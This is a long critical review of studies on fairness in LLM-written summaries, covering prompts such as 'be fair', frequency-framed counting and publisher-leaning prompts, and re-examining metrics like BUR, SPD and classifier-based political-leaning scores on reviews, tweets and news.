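The model may have guessed some of the authors' genders. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) cites earlier studies that found recognisable differences between men's and women's posts, and Dash and colleagues found that women criticised Claritin much more than men did. In both of the Claritin sources that Zhang and colleagues print, men make a sexual pun on the name of Claritin-D, a version of the drug, but one of the women makes the same joke. Such cues may be of little help with only ten tweets, even if they are reliable over thousands.

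More likely, the instruction made the model draw more evenly on the whole source. A summariser can represent groups proportionally on average without group labels. If it gives every tweet the same chance of contributing, a group with 20% of the tweets will supply about 20% of the material over many summaries. The mention of percentages and random mixing might have led GPT-3.5 to do this, and any other request for balance might have had the same effect.

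Even coverage can reduce BUR only so far, however, because BUR scores each summary separately. Suppose that men and women each wrote half of a large source, and that a summary consists of ten equally long statements, each from a tweet chosen at random. To pass at a tolerance of 0.8, the summary needs four, five or six statements from men, and 34% of such summaries would fail by chance alone. If men wrote 20% of the source, the summary needs two or three statements from men, and 50% would fail. Real summaries blend tweets and don't divide into ten equal parts, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a model that cannot tell the groups apart would still produce many unfair summaries, however carefully someone worded the request.

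Alternatively, the instruction may have changed little besides the model's choice of words. Under word matching, a small change in vocabulary can move a summary across the pass mark.

Putting a false percentage in the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the men's share of the summary rose when the prompt listed men as 80% of the authors instead of 20%, the model would have to be using the number, presumably by guessing which authors were men. If their share stayed the same, the number would be irrelevant, and the benefit would come from more even coverage or from different words.

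### When the fairer score goes to the less informative summary

Zhang and colleagues print one pair of Claritin summaries to show the instruction's effect. The source has two tweets by men and eight by women. One man mentions Mucinex and Claritin at a pharmacy, and the other makes a pun. One woman took two Claritin, five aspirins and a whole bag of cough drops and still felt terrible. Another prefers Claritin because it works better for her. Most of the other women just mention having or taking the drug, or joke about it.

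Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 wrote that the reviews were mixed, with some people finding Claritin effective and others using it as a joke or experiencing "negative side effects". With the instruction, it wrote that Claritin "seems to work well for many people", that others joke about its potential effects, and that the reviews overall indicate that it relieves allergy symptoms. The first summary counted as unfair and the second as fair.

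Someone deciding whether to take the drug would learn less from the fair summary, because it omits the negative side effects and any sign that opinions differed. In defence of the instruction, the unfair summary wasn't accurate either, since none of the ten tweets clearly reports a side effect. The closest is from a woman who still felt terrible, quite possibly from her illness. But she was dissatisfied, and the unfair summary at least conveyed that somebody was. The fair summary presents one woman's preference as a general verdict. In the full collection, complaints and serious side effects distinguish the women's tweets, so summaries that changed in this way would lose the content that made fair representation important.

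The scores in this example are also hard to reproduce. In a hand count of every word that a summary shares with the tweets, women's tweets account for 12 of 16 matches (75%) without the instruction and 11 of 17 (65%) with it. Women wrote about 83% of the words in the source, so by this count the instruction moved their share further from its target. The researchers' program probably handles some words or punctuation marks differently. If very common words such as "a" and "the" are excluded, the women's share is 60% without the instruction and 67% with it, about the pass mark. The entire gain then comes from the word "get", which the second summary uses in "get through their day" and one woman used in a tweet about getting to work.

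One example can't show how often this happens, but the researchers also had annotators rate the quality of 20 Claritin summaries for each version of the prompt:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a factual error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Readability and fluency (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 3.80 |

Coherence fell by half a point, a drop that Zhang and colleagues do not comment on. They conclude that their methods do not significantly hurt factuality, and the share of summaries with errors was the same. But with only 20 summaries per prompt, the standard error of a difference between two such shares is about 15 percentage points, so the test could have missed a considerable increase in errors. Without a measure of how much the ratings varied, it is also impossible to tell whether the drop in coherence is more than chance. If the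 drop is real, it is a noticeable loss to weigh against the 3.6-point fall in BUR.

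## General appeals to fairness and counting before summarising

The quota in the Claritin test only works if the person writing the prompt already knows how the source is divided. A general appeal such as "be fair" is much easier to write. In *REFER*, Huang and colleagues tested whether such an appeal makes summaries fairer, and whether having the model count the opinions on each side before writing helps more.

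They used Amazon reviews, divided into positive and negative, and the election tweets that Dash and colleagues had collected, divided into pro-Democratic and pro-Republican. Unlike the genders in the Claritin test, these groups are often recognisable from the text. The researchers built 900 source sets from each collection, each containing eight reviews of one product or 30 tweets. The two sides are equal in 300 sets. In the other 600, one side has 75% of the texts, and each side is the majority in half of these sets.

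The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. All ran at a temperature close to zero. The researchers computed BUR, UER and SOF with BARTScore, the matching method that had agreed best with human annotators.

### Asking the model to be fair

The baseline prompt is the one Zhang and colleagues used. One variant puts "be fair with your output" in front of it, and another gives the model the persona "You are an unbiased person". The table shows BUR on the reviews, in percent.

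| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.59 | 54.67 | 55.37 | 57.19 | 58.22 |
| "Be fair" | 56.56 | 54.67 | 55.22 | 59.33 | 58.19 |
| "Unbiased person" | 57.33 | 55.22 | 54.93 | 57.04 | 59.00 |

Neither appeal had a measurable effect. The best result, for GPT-3.5 with "be fair", was about nine fewer unfair summaries out of 900. The largest change was a 2.1-point rise in BUR for Llama 8B, which is less than one standard error by the rough calculation used for the Claritin results. Averaged over the five models, BUR was 56.6% with the baseline prompt, 56.8% with "be fair" and 56.7% with the persona. UER never changed by more than about a fifth of a point.

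Huang and colleagues had reason to expect this. They cite psychological research in which warning people about their overconfidence did little or nothing to correct it. A simpler explanation is that "be fair" contains almost no information. It doesn't specify that the fairness is owed to the reviewers, or whether a minority of two reviewers out of eight should get a quarter of the summary or half of it. A summary that already describes both good and bad points could reasonably count as fair, leaving the model nothing to change.

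Earlier work on stereotypes found much the same. In *Thinking Fair and Slow*, Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues (2024) compared simple appeals with structured prompts that take a model through several steps. One test uses sentences with a missing last word and measures how often a model gives the stereotyped ending a higher probability than the opposite one. The ideal is 50%. Four small open models scored between 63.7% and 66.1%. When the researchers added a statement that the text was unbiased and did not discriminate, all four got slightly worse, scoring between 65.4% and 67.4%.

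A longer procedure worked better, bringing the scores down to between 58.6 and 61.9%. The model completed the sentence, wrote down what its completion implied, and then tried again, given both texts. Completing a sentence is a different task from dividing a summary between groups, so these scores don't apply to summarisation. But the study gave later researchers a reason to try prompts that set the model an intermediate task, and Huang and colleagues adapted one of its ideas for news articles in *When Bigger Isn't Better*.

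### The frequency-framed prompt

*REFER* adds a counting step. Its frequency-framed prompt instructs the model to determine how many of the eight reviews are positive and how many negative, and then to "generate a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions". The baseline prompt comes after these instructions. The user has to name the two sides but doesn't need to know how many reviews are on each.

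The idea comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who found with Ulrich Hoffrage that people reason better about counts than about percentages. Their best-known example is a problem about breast cancer screening, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reproduces. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 get a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 1,030 women test positive and 80 of them have cancer, which is about 7.8%. Nearly everyone gets the problem wrong when it is given in percentages (1% have cancer, the test detects 80% of cases, and it gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women).

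Counts help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems, but only to a limited extent. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants solved such problems with counts, compared with 4% with probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss examined why most people still fail with counts and found that many participants had turned them back into probabilities before calculating.

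It is unclear whether any of this should help a language model write a summary. The participants in these studies receive the counts and have to combine them, whereas a model given the frequency-framed prompt has to produce the counts itself. It then has nothing to combine, since six negative reviews out of eight means that the summary should be mostly negative. Huang and colleagues treat the analogy as a source of ideas for prompts and do not claim that models and people reason alike.

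The researchers tested counting alone and in four combinations. Three added a phrase before the frequency-framed prompt: "be fair with your output", "You are an unbiased person", or "Let's think step by step", a common way of getting a model to reason before it answers. The fourth divided the work among four separately prompted copies of the model. One wrote a summary, one counted the opinions, one compared the summary with the counts, and one revised the summary based on that comparison.

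The prompt from the previous section that gives the true counts did best on SOF and on a sentence-based score described below. A prompt that labelled each review as positive or negative would give the model even more information and might do better, so this result is not necessarily the theoretical upper bound that the researchers call it. The prompt with the true counts also follows Gigerenzer's idea more closely in one respect than the frequency-framed prompt does, because it states the counts, as his problems do.

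The word "balanced" in both prompts is ambiguous. A "balanced" summary of six negative and two positive reviews could give each side half, which is equal fairness. A summary that "accurately reflects the frequency" gives the negative side three-quarters, which is ratio fairness. The scores measure only ratio fairness.

### Results on the reviews

The main table lists each counting prompt's score as a difference from the same prompt without counting. The paper's discussion only makes sense if a plus means that the score rose, which is a deterioration because lower scores are better, although the caption describes a plus as an improvement. For example, the discussion names Llama 8B as the exception that counting did not help, and the table gives that model a plus of 5.03 on BUR. The arrows in the appendix also show that model getting worse. With the signs read this way, the BUR results on the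 reviews are as follows.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.59 | 54.67 | 55.37 | 57.19 | 58.22 | 56.6 |
| Counting alone | 58.81 | 53.30 | 56.70 | 62.22 | 59.67 | 58.1 |
| Counting, "be fair" | 55.96 | 53.30 | 54.11 | 57.96 | 56.70 | 55.6 |
| Counting, persona | 56.33 | 53.33 | 54.33 | 56.96 | 55.33 | 55.3 |
| Counting, step by step | 56.67 | 51.44 | 52.74 | 56.74 | 55.59 | 54.6 |
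| Counting, four copies | 56.81 | 56.00 | 54.56 | 59.44 | 57.33 | 56.8 |

Counting alone made four of the five models less fair. The clearest BUR change in the table was for the worse, a rise of five points for Llama 8B, or about 2.2 standard errors.

Counting combined with step-by-step reasoning worked best, lowering BUR for all five models, by two points on average and by a little over three at most. None of these drops reaches two standard errors by the rough method, though a paired comparison on the same source sets might well give a clearer result. "Let's think step by step" without counting gave an average BUR of 56.4%, practically the same as the baseline, so the reasoning phrase alone does not explain the gain.

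Oddly, "be fair" had no effect alone but lowered the average in the table from 58.1 to 55.6% when placed before the frequency-framed prompt, which includes counting. The persona and the reasoning phrase had similar effects. Perhaps any opening phrase makes the models more likely to carry out the counting step, but the paper doesn't report how often they counted under each prompt, or how often they counted correctly, so it is hard to say whether accurate counts caused the decreases.

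Splitting the work among four copies of the model gave disappointing results, given that it takes four calls where the other prompts take one. Huang and colleagues suggest that frequency-based reasoning works best within a single train of thought.

### Scores that hardly respond to the election summaries

On the election tweets, BUR is nearly the same whatever the prompt. Without counting, 19 of the 25 combinations of model and prompt have a BUR of exactly 66.67%, and the other six range from 66.33% to 66.78%. With counting, the range widens only slightly, from 64.56% to 67.11%. It would be remarkable if five models of very different ability, under ten prompts, all wrote unfair summaries for almost exactly two-thirds of the source sets.

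Two-thirds is also the proportion of source sets in which one side has 75% of the tweets. Suppose that the scoring method gave both sides half of every summary, regardless of the text. The balanced sets would all pass. In every skewed set the majority would need at least 0.8 × 75% = 60% of the summary, and would fail with 50%. BUR would be

$$\frac{0 + 100 + 100}{3} = 66.67\%$$

The same assumption predicts UER. A balanced set has no shortfall. In a skewed set the majority is 25 points short and the minority 0 points short, for an average of 12.5. Over the three kinds of set, this gives

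$$\text{UER} = \frac{0 + 12.5 + 12.5}{3} = 8.33$$

The reported values are between 8.36 and 8.91. The appendix gives SOF as a fraction, separately for each kind of set. For a single summary with two groups, SOF equals UER. The prediction is therefore 0 for the balanced sets, where the reported values are 0.01 or 0.02, and 0.125 for the skewed sets, where they are 0.12 or 0.13.

This agreement is inferred from the published numbers, and Huang and colleagues do not discuss it. It suggests that the scores mainly reflect the make-up of the source sets and depend little on what the models wrote. If so, the tweets cannot show whether any of these prompts works, and the small improvements in UER are not evidence of fairer summaries. The largest improvement, for Llama 70B with counting and step-by-step reasoning, is from 8.87 to 8.36, which is almost exactly the value for a constant half-and-half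 verdict.

This verdict is plausible because tied BARTScores become equal shares. A sentence saying that people disagree about the candidates is about equally probable given either side's tweets, and having three times as many tweets doesn't automatically raise a side's score. With the softmax constant of 0.1, the majority reaches 60% of the summary only if its score exceeds the minority's by at least $0.1 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.041$. In Zhang and colleagues' results, BARTScore-based shares agreed with human annotations on Claritin summaries, but those sources were shorter and the two groups were men and women rather than political camps.

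Another possibility is that the models really gave each camp half of the summary every time. They would then satisfy equal fairness in every set and fail ratio fairness in exactly two-thirds of them. This seems unlikely for the baseline prompt, which mentions neither camps nor balance, and the sentence-based score contradicts it. Replacing the summaries with tweets copied from one camp, as Zhang and colleagues did for Claritin, would be a direct check. If BUR stayed near 66.67%, the score would be useless for these tweets.

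The review scores are close to being stuck in the same way, although BUR falls well below two-thirds. On skewed sets of reviews, SOF was about 0.12 with most baseline prompts, which corresponds to the majority getting about 51% of the summary when it should get 75%. Counting with step-by-step reasoning lowered SOF to about 0.11 for every model except Llama 8B, which corresponds to a majority share of roughly 53%. Taken at face value, the best prompt closed about two percentage points of a 24-point gap.

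### Labelling each statement

The sentence-based score is Second-Order SPD (statistical parity difference), from here on SPD. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, introduced it to show which side a summary favours, which BUR and UER do not do. A language model splits the summary into statements with one opinion each. A classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) then labels each statement as left- or right-leaning, and the labels give each side's share. If $P_L$ and $P_R$ are the two sides' shares of the source and $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ their shares of the summary, then

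$$\text{SPD} = \frac{(P_L - P_R) - (Q_L - Q_R)}{2} = P_L - Q_L$$

The second step holds because each pair of shares adds up to 1. So for two groups, SPD is the left's shortfall, and a negative value means the right is underrepresented. *REFER* reports the absolute value of SPD and applies the same method to positive and negative statements in the reviews.

SPD makes it possible to work backwards to the summaries. For GPT-4o with the baseline prompt, SPD on the mostly Republican tweets is 0.55. Republicans have 75% of those tweets and can't be overrepresented by more than 25 points, so they must be 55 points short, which leaves them with 20% of the summary. The table repeats this calculation for other sets, on the assumption that the same side is short throughout. (It uses the appendix, because the main table seems to have swapped the SPD values of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.)

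| Share of the summary when the source share is | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican tweets, GPT-4o | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Republican tweets, Llama 70B | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| Negative reviews, GPT-4o | 28% | 18% | 10% |
| Negative reviews, Llama 70B | 33% | 21% | 12% |

For the tweets, the classifier's results are no more credible than the BARTScore results, and the two methods disagree. When Republicans wrote three-quarters of the tweets, BARTScore attributes about half of the summary to them, while the classifier attributes a fifth or less. The classifier's estimate also barely changes with the source, rising by five percentage points for GPT-4o's summaries when the Republican share of the tweets triples.

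Either the models write Democratic-leaning summaries of almost anything, or the classifier tends to label a model's restrained prose as Democratic. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on real tweets, but it was trained only on partisan tweets, so it has no neutral label. It has to assign even a statement such as "many users urge people to vote" to one party or the other. The paper reports no human ratings that could show which explanation is right.

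For the reviews, the implied share of criticism in the summaries rises with its share of the source but remains far too low. Product summaries could plausibly tilt towards praise, and counting appears to help. When both prompts included step-by-step reasoning, counting lowered GPT-3.5's SPD by 14% on balanced sets, 20% on mostly positive sets and 6% on mostly negative ones. The implied share of criticism rose by between three and five percentage points on each kind of set.

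Some of that gain may come from the counting sentence. Huang and colleagues print a summary by Llama 70B that opens "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative". Split into single opinions, that sentence yields one positive and one negative statement, and it would do the same if the counts were seven and one. Adding this pair to a summary that is mostly praise raises the share of criticism. For example, a summary with one critical statement out of eight would then have two out of ten, an increase from 12.5% to 20%. Huang and colleagues do not mention removing such sentences before scoring.

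For a reader, however, the counting sentence may be the best part of the summary, because it shows how opinion divides. Without it, the reader could only guess from the space each side gets. Neither BARTScore nor SPD rewards correct counts or specifically penalises wrong ones, although a miscount would mislead the reader more than a slightly lopsided paragraph would.

Huang and colleagues report that several of the gains in SOF and SPD are statistically significant, especially on the skewed sets. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which is not a paired test, so it may have missed some differences. But five pairs of prompts, four models, three kinds of set, two scores and two collections make 240 possible comparisons. About 12 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and they mention no correction for this. Even a two-point gain can be significant if it is consistent, so a significant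 gain is not necessarily a large one.

### Whether the model does the counting

Counting clearly backfired only for Llama 8B, and the researchers print an example. They gave both Llama models the same eight reviews, apparently of a water filter, with the counting and step-by-step prompt. The 70B model started with the counts and then described what each side said. The 8B model skipped the counting and began "Overall, this product has mixed reviews". Its summary covered much the same points as the 70B model's, including the price, the taste of the water and the returns. The 8B model's summaries also varied more in length than those of any other model, with the middle half running from about 95 to 205 words.

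The researchers conclude from this that the prompt's benefit depends on how well a model follows complex instructions, and they leave Llama 8B out of their significance tests. This fits the 2023 Llama 2 results, where the quota made a weaker model's summaries of election tweets less fair. But a single printed example can't show how often Llama 8B failed to count, and excluding the worst performer makes the results look more uniform than they were.

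Among the other four models, the ones that followed instructions better did not reliably gain more. Counting with step-by-step reasoning reduced SPD more for GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, than for GPT-4o on two of the three kinds of review set. For Llama 70B, the same prompt made SPD slightly worse on balanced sets and 10% worse on mostly negative ones. The evidence supports little more than the claim that the prompt is harmful below a minimum level of ability.

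A later experiment suggests that this minimum has little to do with size. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of summarising professional critics' film reviews. In the first, the model was prompted to merge all the reviews into a summary itself. In the second, a large model first recorded each critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then found the overall verdict that disagreed least with the individual critics, and the model being tested only had to put it into words.

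Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated from 1 to 10 how accurately each summary conveyed how common the different opinions were:

| Who combines the opinions | GPT-5 | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, while writing | 6.83 | 6.67 | 6.87 | 3.52 | 1.31 |
| A formula, beforehand | 6.23 | 6.93 | 6.80 | 6.96 | 6.62 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but did as well as GPT-5 when it combined the reviews itself. The two Llama models did badly at this but caught up once the formula did it for them, so their weakness was in weighing the opinions rather than writing about them. The comparison somewhat overstates the formula's benefit, because a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters had already read the reviews and extracted the verdicts. The test also included no fairness instruction, and the ratings come from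 a model, although the researchers' own reading of summaries for 50 films led to a similar conclusion.

For someone using a small model, this suggests doing the counting in a separate program, which can label each review and add up the labels. The prompt can then state the totals, as in the version Huang and colleagues found fairest, which gave the true counts. The labels would contain some errors, and nobody has published a test of how many errors the method can tolerate.

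### Newer models

As of December 2026, no published study has tested a fairness instruction or a counting prompt on summaries by a model released that year. The newest models in *REFER* date from the summer of 2024. *When Bigger Isn't Better* came out in April 2026 but used older models, namely Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Llama 8B's failure is a poor guide to how the counting prompt would work today. Current models will seldom ignore an instruction to count eight reviews, and the results for GPT-5 and Qwen3 suggest that newer models can combine conflicting opinions without a formula. Newer models may also gain less from the prompt, because many already reason at length before they answer and could count without being told to. The failure of "be fair" is more likely to persist, because the instruction doesn't specify which groups or which standard the user means, and a more capable model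 would still lack that information.

There is some evidence that models newer than those tested in *REFER* also underrepresent some groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of several public questions and asked participants whether they thought their view was in the minority. On the two questions examined in detail, every model's summaries represented participants who thought they held a minority view less well than the other participants. The prompts were not designed to prevent this, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap counting or a clearer instruction would have closed.

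## Political news and several kinds of fairness at once

BUR, UER, SOF and SPD all compare a group's share of the summary with its share of the source, so they don't measure whether a prompt that evens out the shares also makes the text blander, drops people's names or makes a politician look worse. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues scored summaries of political news in five ways, with and without four fairness prompts.

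They built their collection, FairNews, from a public archive of 2.7 million articles from 27 American publications. A program grouped articles that appeared within three days of each other and used similar words. The researchers then merged overlapping groups by hand, and one of them checked the result by reading 30 events. Of the 181 events, 75 have three articles and 57 have four. The researchers labelled each article with the political leaning that AllSides assigns to its publisher. This is a tolerable shortcut, since Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) found in *We Can Detect Your Bias* that only 3.11% of 34,737 articles had a different AllSides label from their publisher.

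The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, four of Meta's Llama 3 and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model summarised every event four times, with the articles in different orders, at a temperature of 0.7. In the baseline prompt, the researchers asked for "a comprehensive summary that combines information" from the articles, and most summaries were 250 to 400 words long.

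### The five scores

The equality gap measures equal fairness. A classifier labels each sentence of the summary as left, centre or right, and the gap is the largest of the three shares minus the smallest. A summary that is 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right has a gap of 50 points.

A second score measures ratio fairness. The same classifier reads the whole summary and gives its confidence in each label, and the researchers treat these confidences as the three sides' shares. They then compute the Wasserstein distance from the source's proportions, which is the amount of share that would have to move, multiplied by how far it would have to go. The paper prints no formula, but its worked examples fit one in which left, centre and right are one step apart. If $p$ is a side's share of the source and $q$ its share of the summary, the distance is then

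$$W = |p_L - q_L| + |p_R - q_R|$$

For a balanced source and the summary above, $W$ is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. The centre does not appear in the formula, so omitting it raises $W$ less than omitting the left or the right. On a balanced source, a summary split evenly between left and right scores 0.33, while one split evenly between left and centre scores 0.50. Classifier confidence is also a poor measure of each side's share of the content, because 65% confidence that a summary leans right does not mean that 65% of its content came from the right.

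The neutral-tone score is the percentage of sentences that a sentiment classifier for news labels as neither positive nor negative. For the entities score, a program finds the names of people, places and organisations in the source and counts how many recur in the summary. No summary could keep them all, and in one printed example the summary has 13 of the source's 74 names, or 17.6%.

The last score compares how positively or negatively the source and summary treat the two names that occur most often in both for each event. In another example, 5% of the source's sentences about Robert Mueller, who led the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, are negative and the rest are neutral. In the summary, 67% are negative. The distance is 0.62, because 62% of the mentions have moved one step from neutral to negative.

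With the baseline prompt, 36 to 53% of sentences were neutral, depending on the model. The summaries kept 7 to 10% of the names. The distance from the source's proportions was between 0.41 and 0.59, and the sentiment distance was between 0.28 and 0.34. Huang and colleagues put the equality gap at about 50 points, but it ranges from 48 to 61 in their table.

A gap of zero is not a realistic target for a short text. If each sentence had an equal and independent chance of getting each label, a summary of $n$ sentences would have an average gap of roughly $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. For 15 sentences that is 25 points, about half of the reported 50.

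### The missing centre

The researchers also gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and measured the leaning of what they wrote. A balanced summary would give each side about 33%. The centre's share was between 4.1 and 22.3%, and it was below 33% for all 13 models. Four of them show the range:

| Share of the summary (%) | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 |
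| Llama 3 70B | 38.2 | 5.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.1 | 6.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.6 | 22.3 | 51.1 |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models and suspect that it comes from their training texts or from the task of summarising itself, but the classifier is at least as plausible a cause.

The classifier is Bucket Research's *PoliticalBiasBERT* (2023), a version of the small language model BERT. Its documentation gives no accuracy figure and lists a paper as "coming soon". Bucket Research trained it on articles that Baly and colleagues had collected. In Baly and colleagues' own experiments, BERT labelled 80% of the test articles correctly when its training had included other articles from the same outlets, but only 37% when the outlets were new to it. Giving every article the same label would have scored 42%. BERT also correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published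 an article 80% of the time. It had evidently learned to recognise outlets' house styles more than political views, and a summary written by Gemma isn't in any outlet's house style.

Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested the classifier that Huang and colleagues used. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of a classifier's labels are right with how many texts of each kind it finds. The classifier scored 57 on the collection it was trained on and 37 and 46 on two other collections of full-length news articles. It scored 29 on news texts averaging 66 words and 22 on statements averaging 11 words. A classifier that guessed left or right at random and never answered "centre" would score about 27 on a balanced set. The equality gap depends on labels for single sentences, so it relies on the classifier for short texts,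 where its scores were lowest. Volf and Simko do not break these scores down by label, so the scores don't prove that "centre" is the label the classifier neglects.

The label "centre" adds to the problem. In the training articles it means a centrist political position, which Baly and colleagues say is not the same as an absence of bias. As with the party labels in *REFER*, a plain sentence, such as one about a judge sending somebody to jail, has no correct label. The left and right articles on an event also report much of what the centrist article does, so a merged summary may contain few sentences whose content is found only in the centrist article.

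Studies that used large language models as judges found the opposite pattern. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 articles, one at a time, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries. Gemini labelled most of the summaries that missed their intended leaning as centre. However, it also overused "centre" when labelling the original articles, so this result may depend on the choice of labeller as much as the missing centre does.

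Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, because they checked their judge model against human ratings. Three web browsers produced 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries, and about 30% of the slanted articles got less slanted ones. The browsers summarised one article at a time and didn't have to merge rival accounts, so these results don't rule out a loss of the centre in FairNews. But they make it unlikely that language models generally turn neutral reporting into partisan prose.

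The classifier cannot explain the whole result, because it labelled 66% of Gemma 27B's output as right-leaning but only 39% of the smallest Qwen model's, for the same events. The models' texts must differ in some way, though the difference might be in style. A simple check would be to run the classifier on sentences from the centrist source articles. If it labelled only a tenth of those "centre", we could expect at most a tenth of a summary to get that label. Huang and colleagues report no such check, and without it the centre's low share is weak evidence of bias in the models.

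### Four prompts with different aims

All four prompts ask for fairness, but they would not all accept the same summary.

| Prompt | How to divide the space | Tone | Leanings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Balanced representation of different perspectives" | Objective, with facts and opinions kept apart | No |
| Persona | An "unbiased" assistant who favours no viewpoint | Not mentioned | No |
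| Step-by-step guidance | Several sides, with one-sided articles summarised in proportion | No opinions of the model's own | No |
| Publisher leanings | In proportion, without artificially equalising | Neutral where possible, but with each article's sentiment preserved | Yes |

An event might have six left-leaning articles, one centrist and one right-leaning. A model could reasonably read the instruction as a request to give each leaning equal space. The prompt with publisher leanings rules this out with the instruction "do not artificially equalise perspectives that are not equally emphasised". If both prompts worked perfectly, the first would narrow the equality gap but increase the distance from the source's proportions, and the second would do the reverse.

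The instructions also differ on views that the articles leave out. The step-by-step guidance instructs the model to note that alternative views exist if it can infer them from the text. The prompt with publisher leanings instructs it not to "invent or infer missing perspectives" and allows only what the articles state or clearly imply.

That last prompt also contradicts itself. If an article expresses negative sentiment towards a senator, a summary cannot both preserve that sentiment and stay neutral. A writer could resolve this by attributing the criticism ("the paper accused her of..."), but the prompt doesn't mention this option.

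### What the prompts changed

Huang and colleagues ran the prompts on all 13 models, but their main fairness comparison covers one mid-sized model from each family. They report fairness scores by prompt only in charts, so the last column below gives the direction of the changes as they describe them. The other figures are baseline scores from their tables.

| Score | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Effect of the prompts |
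|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences (higher is better) | 48.9% | 44.1% | 41.1% | Mostly up, most with publisher leanings and least with step-by-step guidance |
| Equality gap (lower is better) | 48.1 | 59.0 | 55.3 | Mixed |
| Distance from source proportions (lower is better) | 0.540 | 0.413 | 0.470 | Mixed, but generally better with the instruction and the persona |
| Entities kept (higher is better) | 10.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | Slightly down in all three families |
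| Sentiment distance (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.282 | Almost none, with the instruction doing best |

No prompt improved all five scores, and the same prompt could help one model family and harm another. The step-by-step guidance had the steadiest results, with no large gains or losses, and the researchers recommend it to anyone unsure which prompt to use. But it also did the least for neutral tone.

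The loss of entities was the most consistent side effect, but it looks larger in the charts than it is. For the baseline charts, the researchers rescaled each score so that the worst result of any model became 0 and the best became 1. The share of entities kept ranged only from about 6.5 to 10.4%, so a drop of one percentage point, which is less than one name out of 74, covers a quarter of the axis. Still, the names dropped first are probably those of minor figures, and a summary can lose a whole viewpoint along with the only person who expressed it.

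Huang and colleagues describe the conflict between their scores as inherent. Their baseline table seems to support this for the two share scores. Across the 13 models, those with a smaller equality gap tended to be further from the source's proportions (a correlation of about −0.74, calculated from the table). But the two targets are the same for the 75 balanced events with three articles, so some of the conflict probably comes from how the scores are measured. One score counts labelled sentences, while the other uses the classifier's confidence in the whole text.

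The prompt that supplied the publishers' leanings lowered summary quality the most. The researchers measured quality as the overlap of words between the summary and the source articles (ROUGE-1). From a baseline of about 37, this prompt lowered the score by 3.2 points for the mid-sized Gemma model and 3.8 for the mid-sized Llama, while the other three prompts lowered it by 0.7 to 1.5. Huang and colleagues conclude that guidance works better than exhaustive information. However, the prompt also calls for a "concise" summary where the baseline calls for a "comprehensive" one, and a shorter text shares fewer words with its sources, so the leanings themselves may have done no harm. Adding them to the baseline prompt and changing nothing else would have shown whether they lowered the score.

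For seven of the nine Llama and Qwen models, quality drops by exactly 3.8 points with this prompt in each of the four article orders. Separately generated summaries are very unlikely to produce the same difference 28 times, especially at a temperature of 0.7. The drops for the two smallest Gemma models vary between 1.2 and 4.7 points, which is closer to what one would expect. The paper does not explain the pattern, so a new run is needed to confirm the size of the loss.

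Word overlap is a poor measure of accuracy. The researchers scored factual consistency for the baseline prompt but not for the other four, so it is unclear whether asking a model to mention views it can only infer leads it to make some up.

### Why sentiment towards people hardly moved

Huang and colleagues suspect that models encode sentiment towards entities too deeply for a prompt to change. They cite *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which found that a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) captures most of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. Removing that direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews by 76%.

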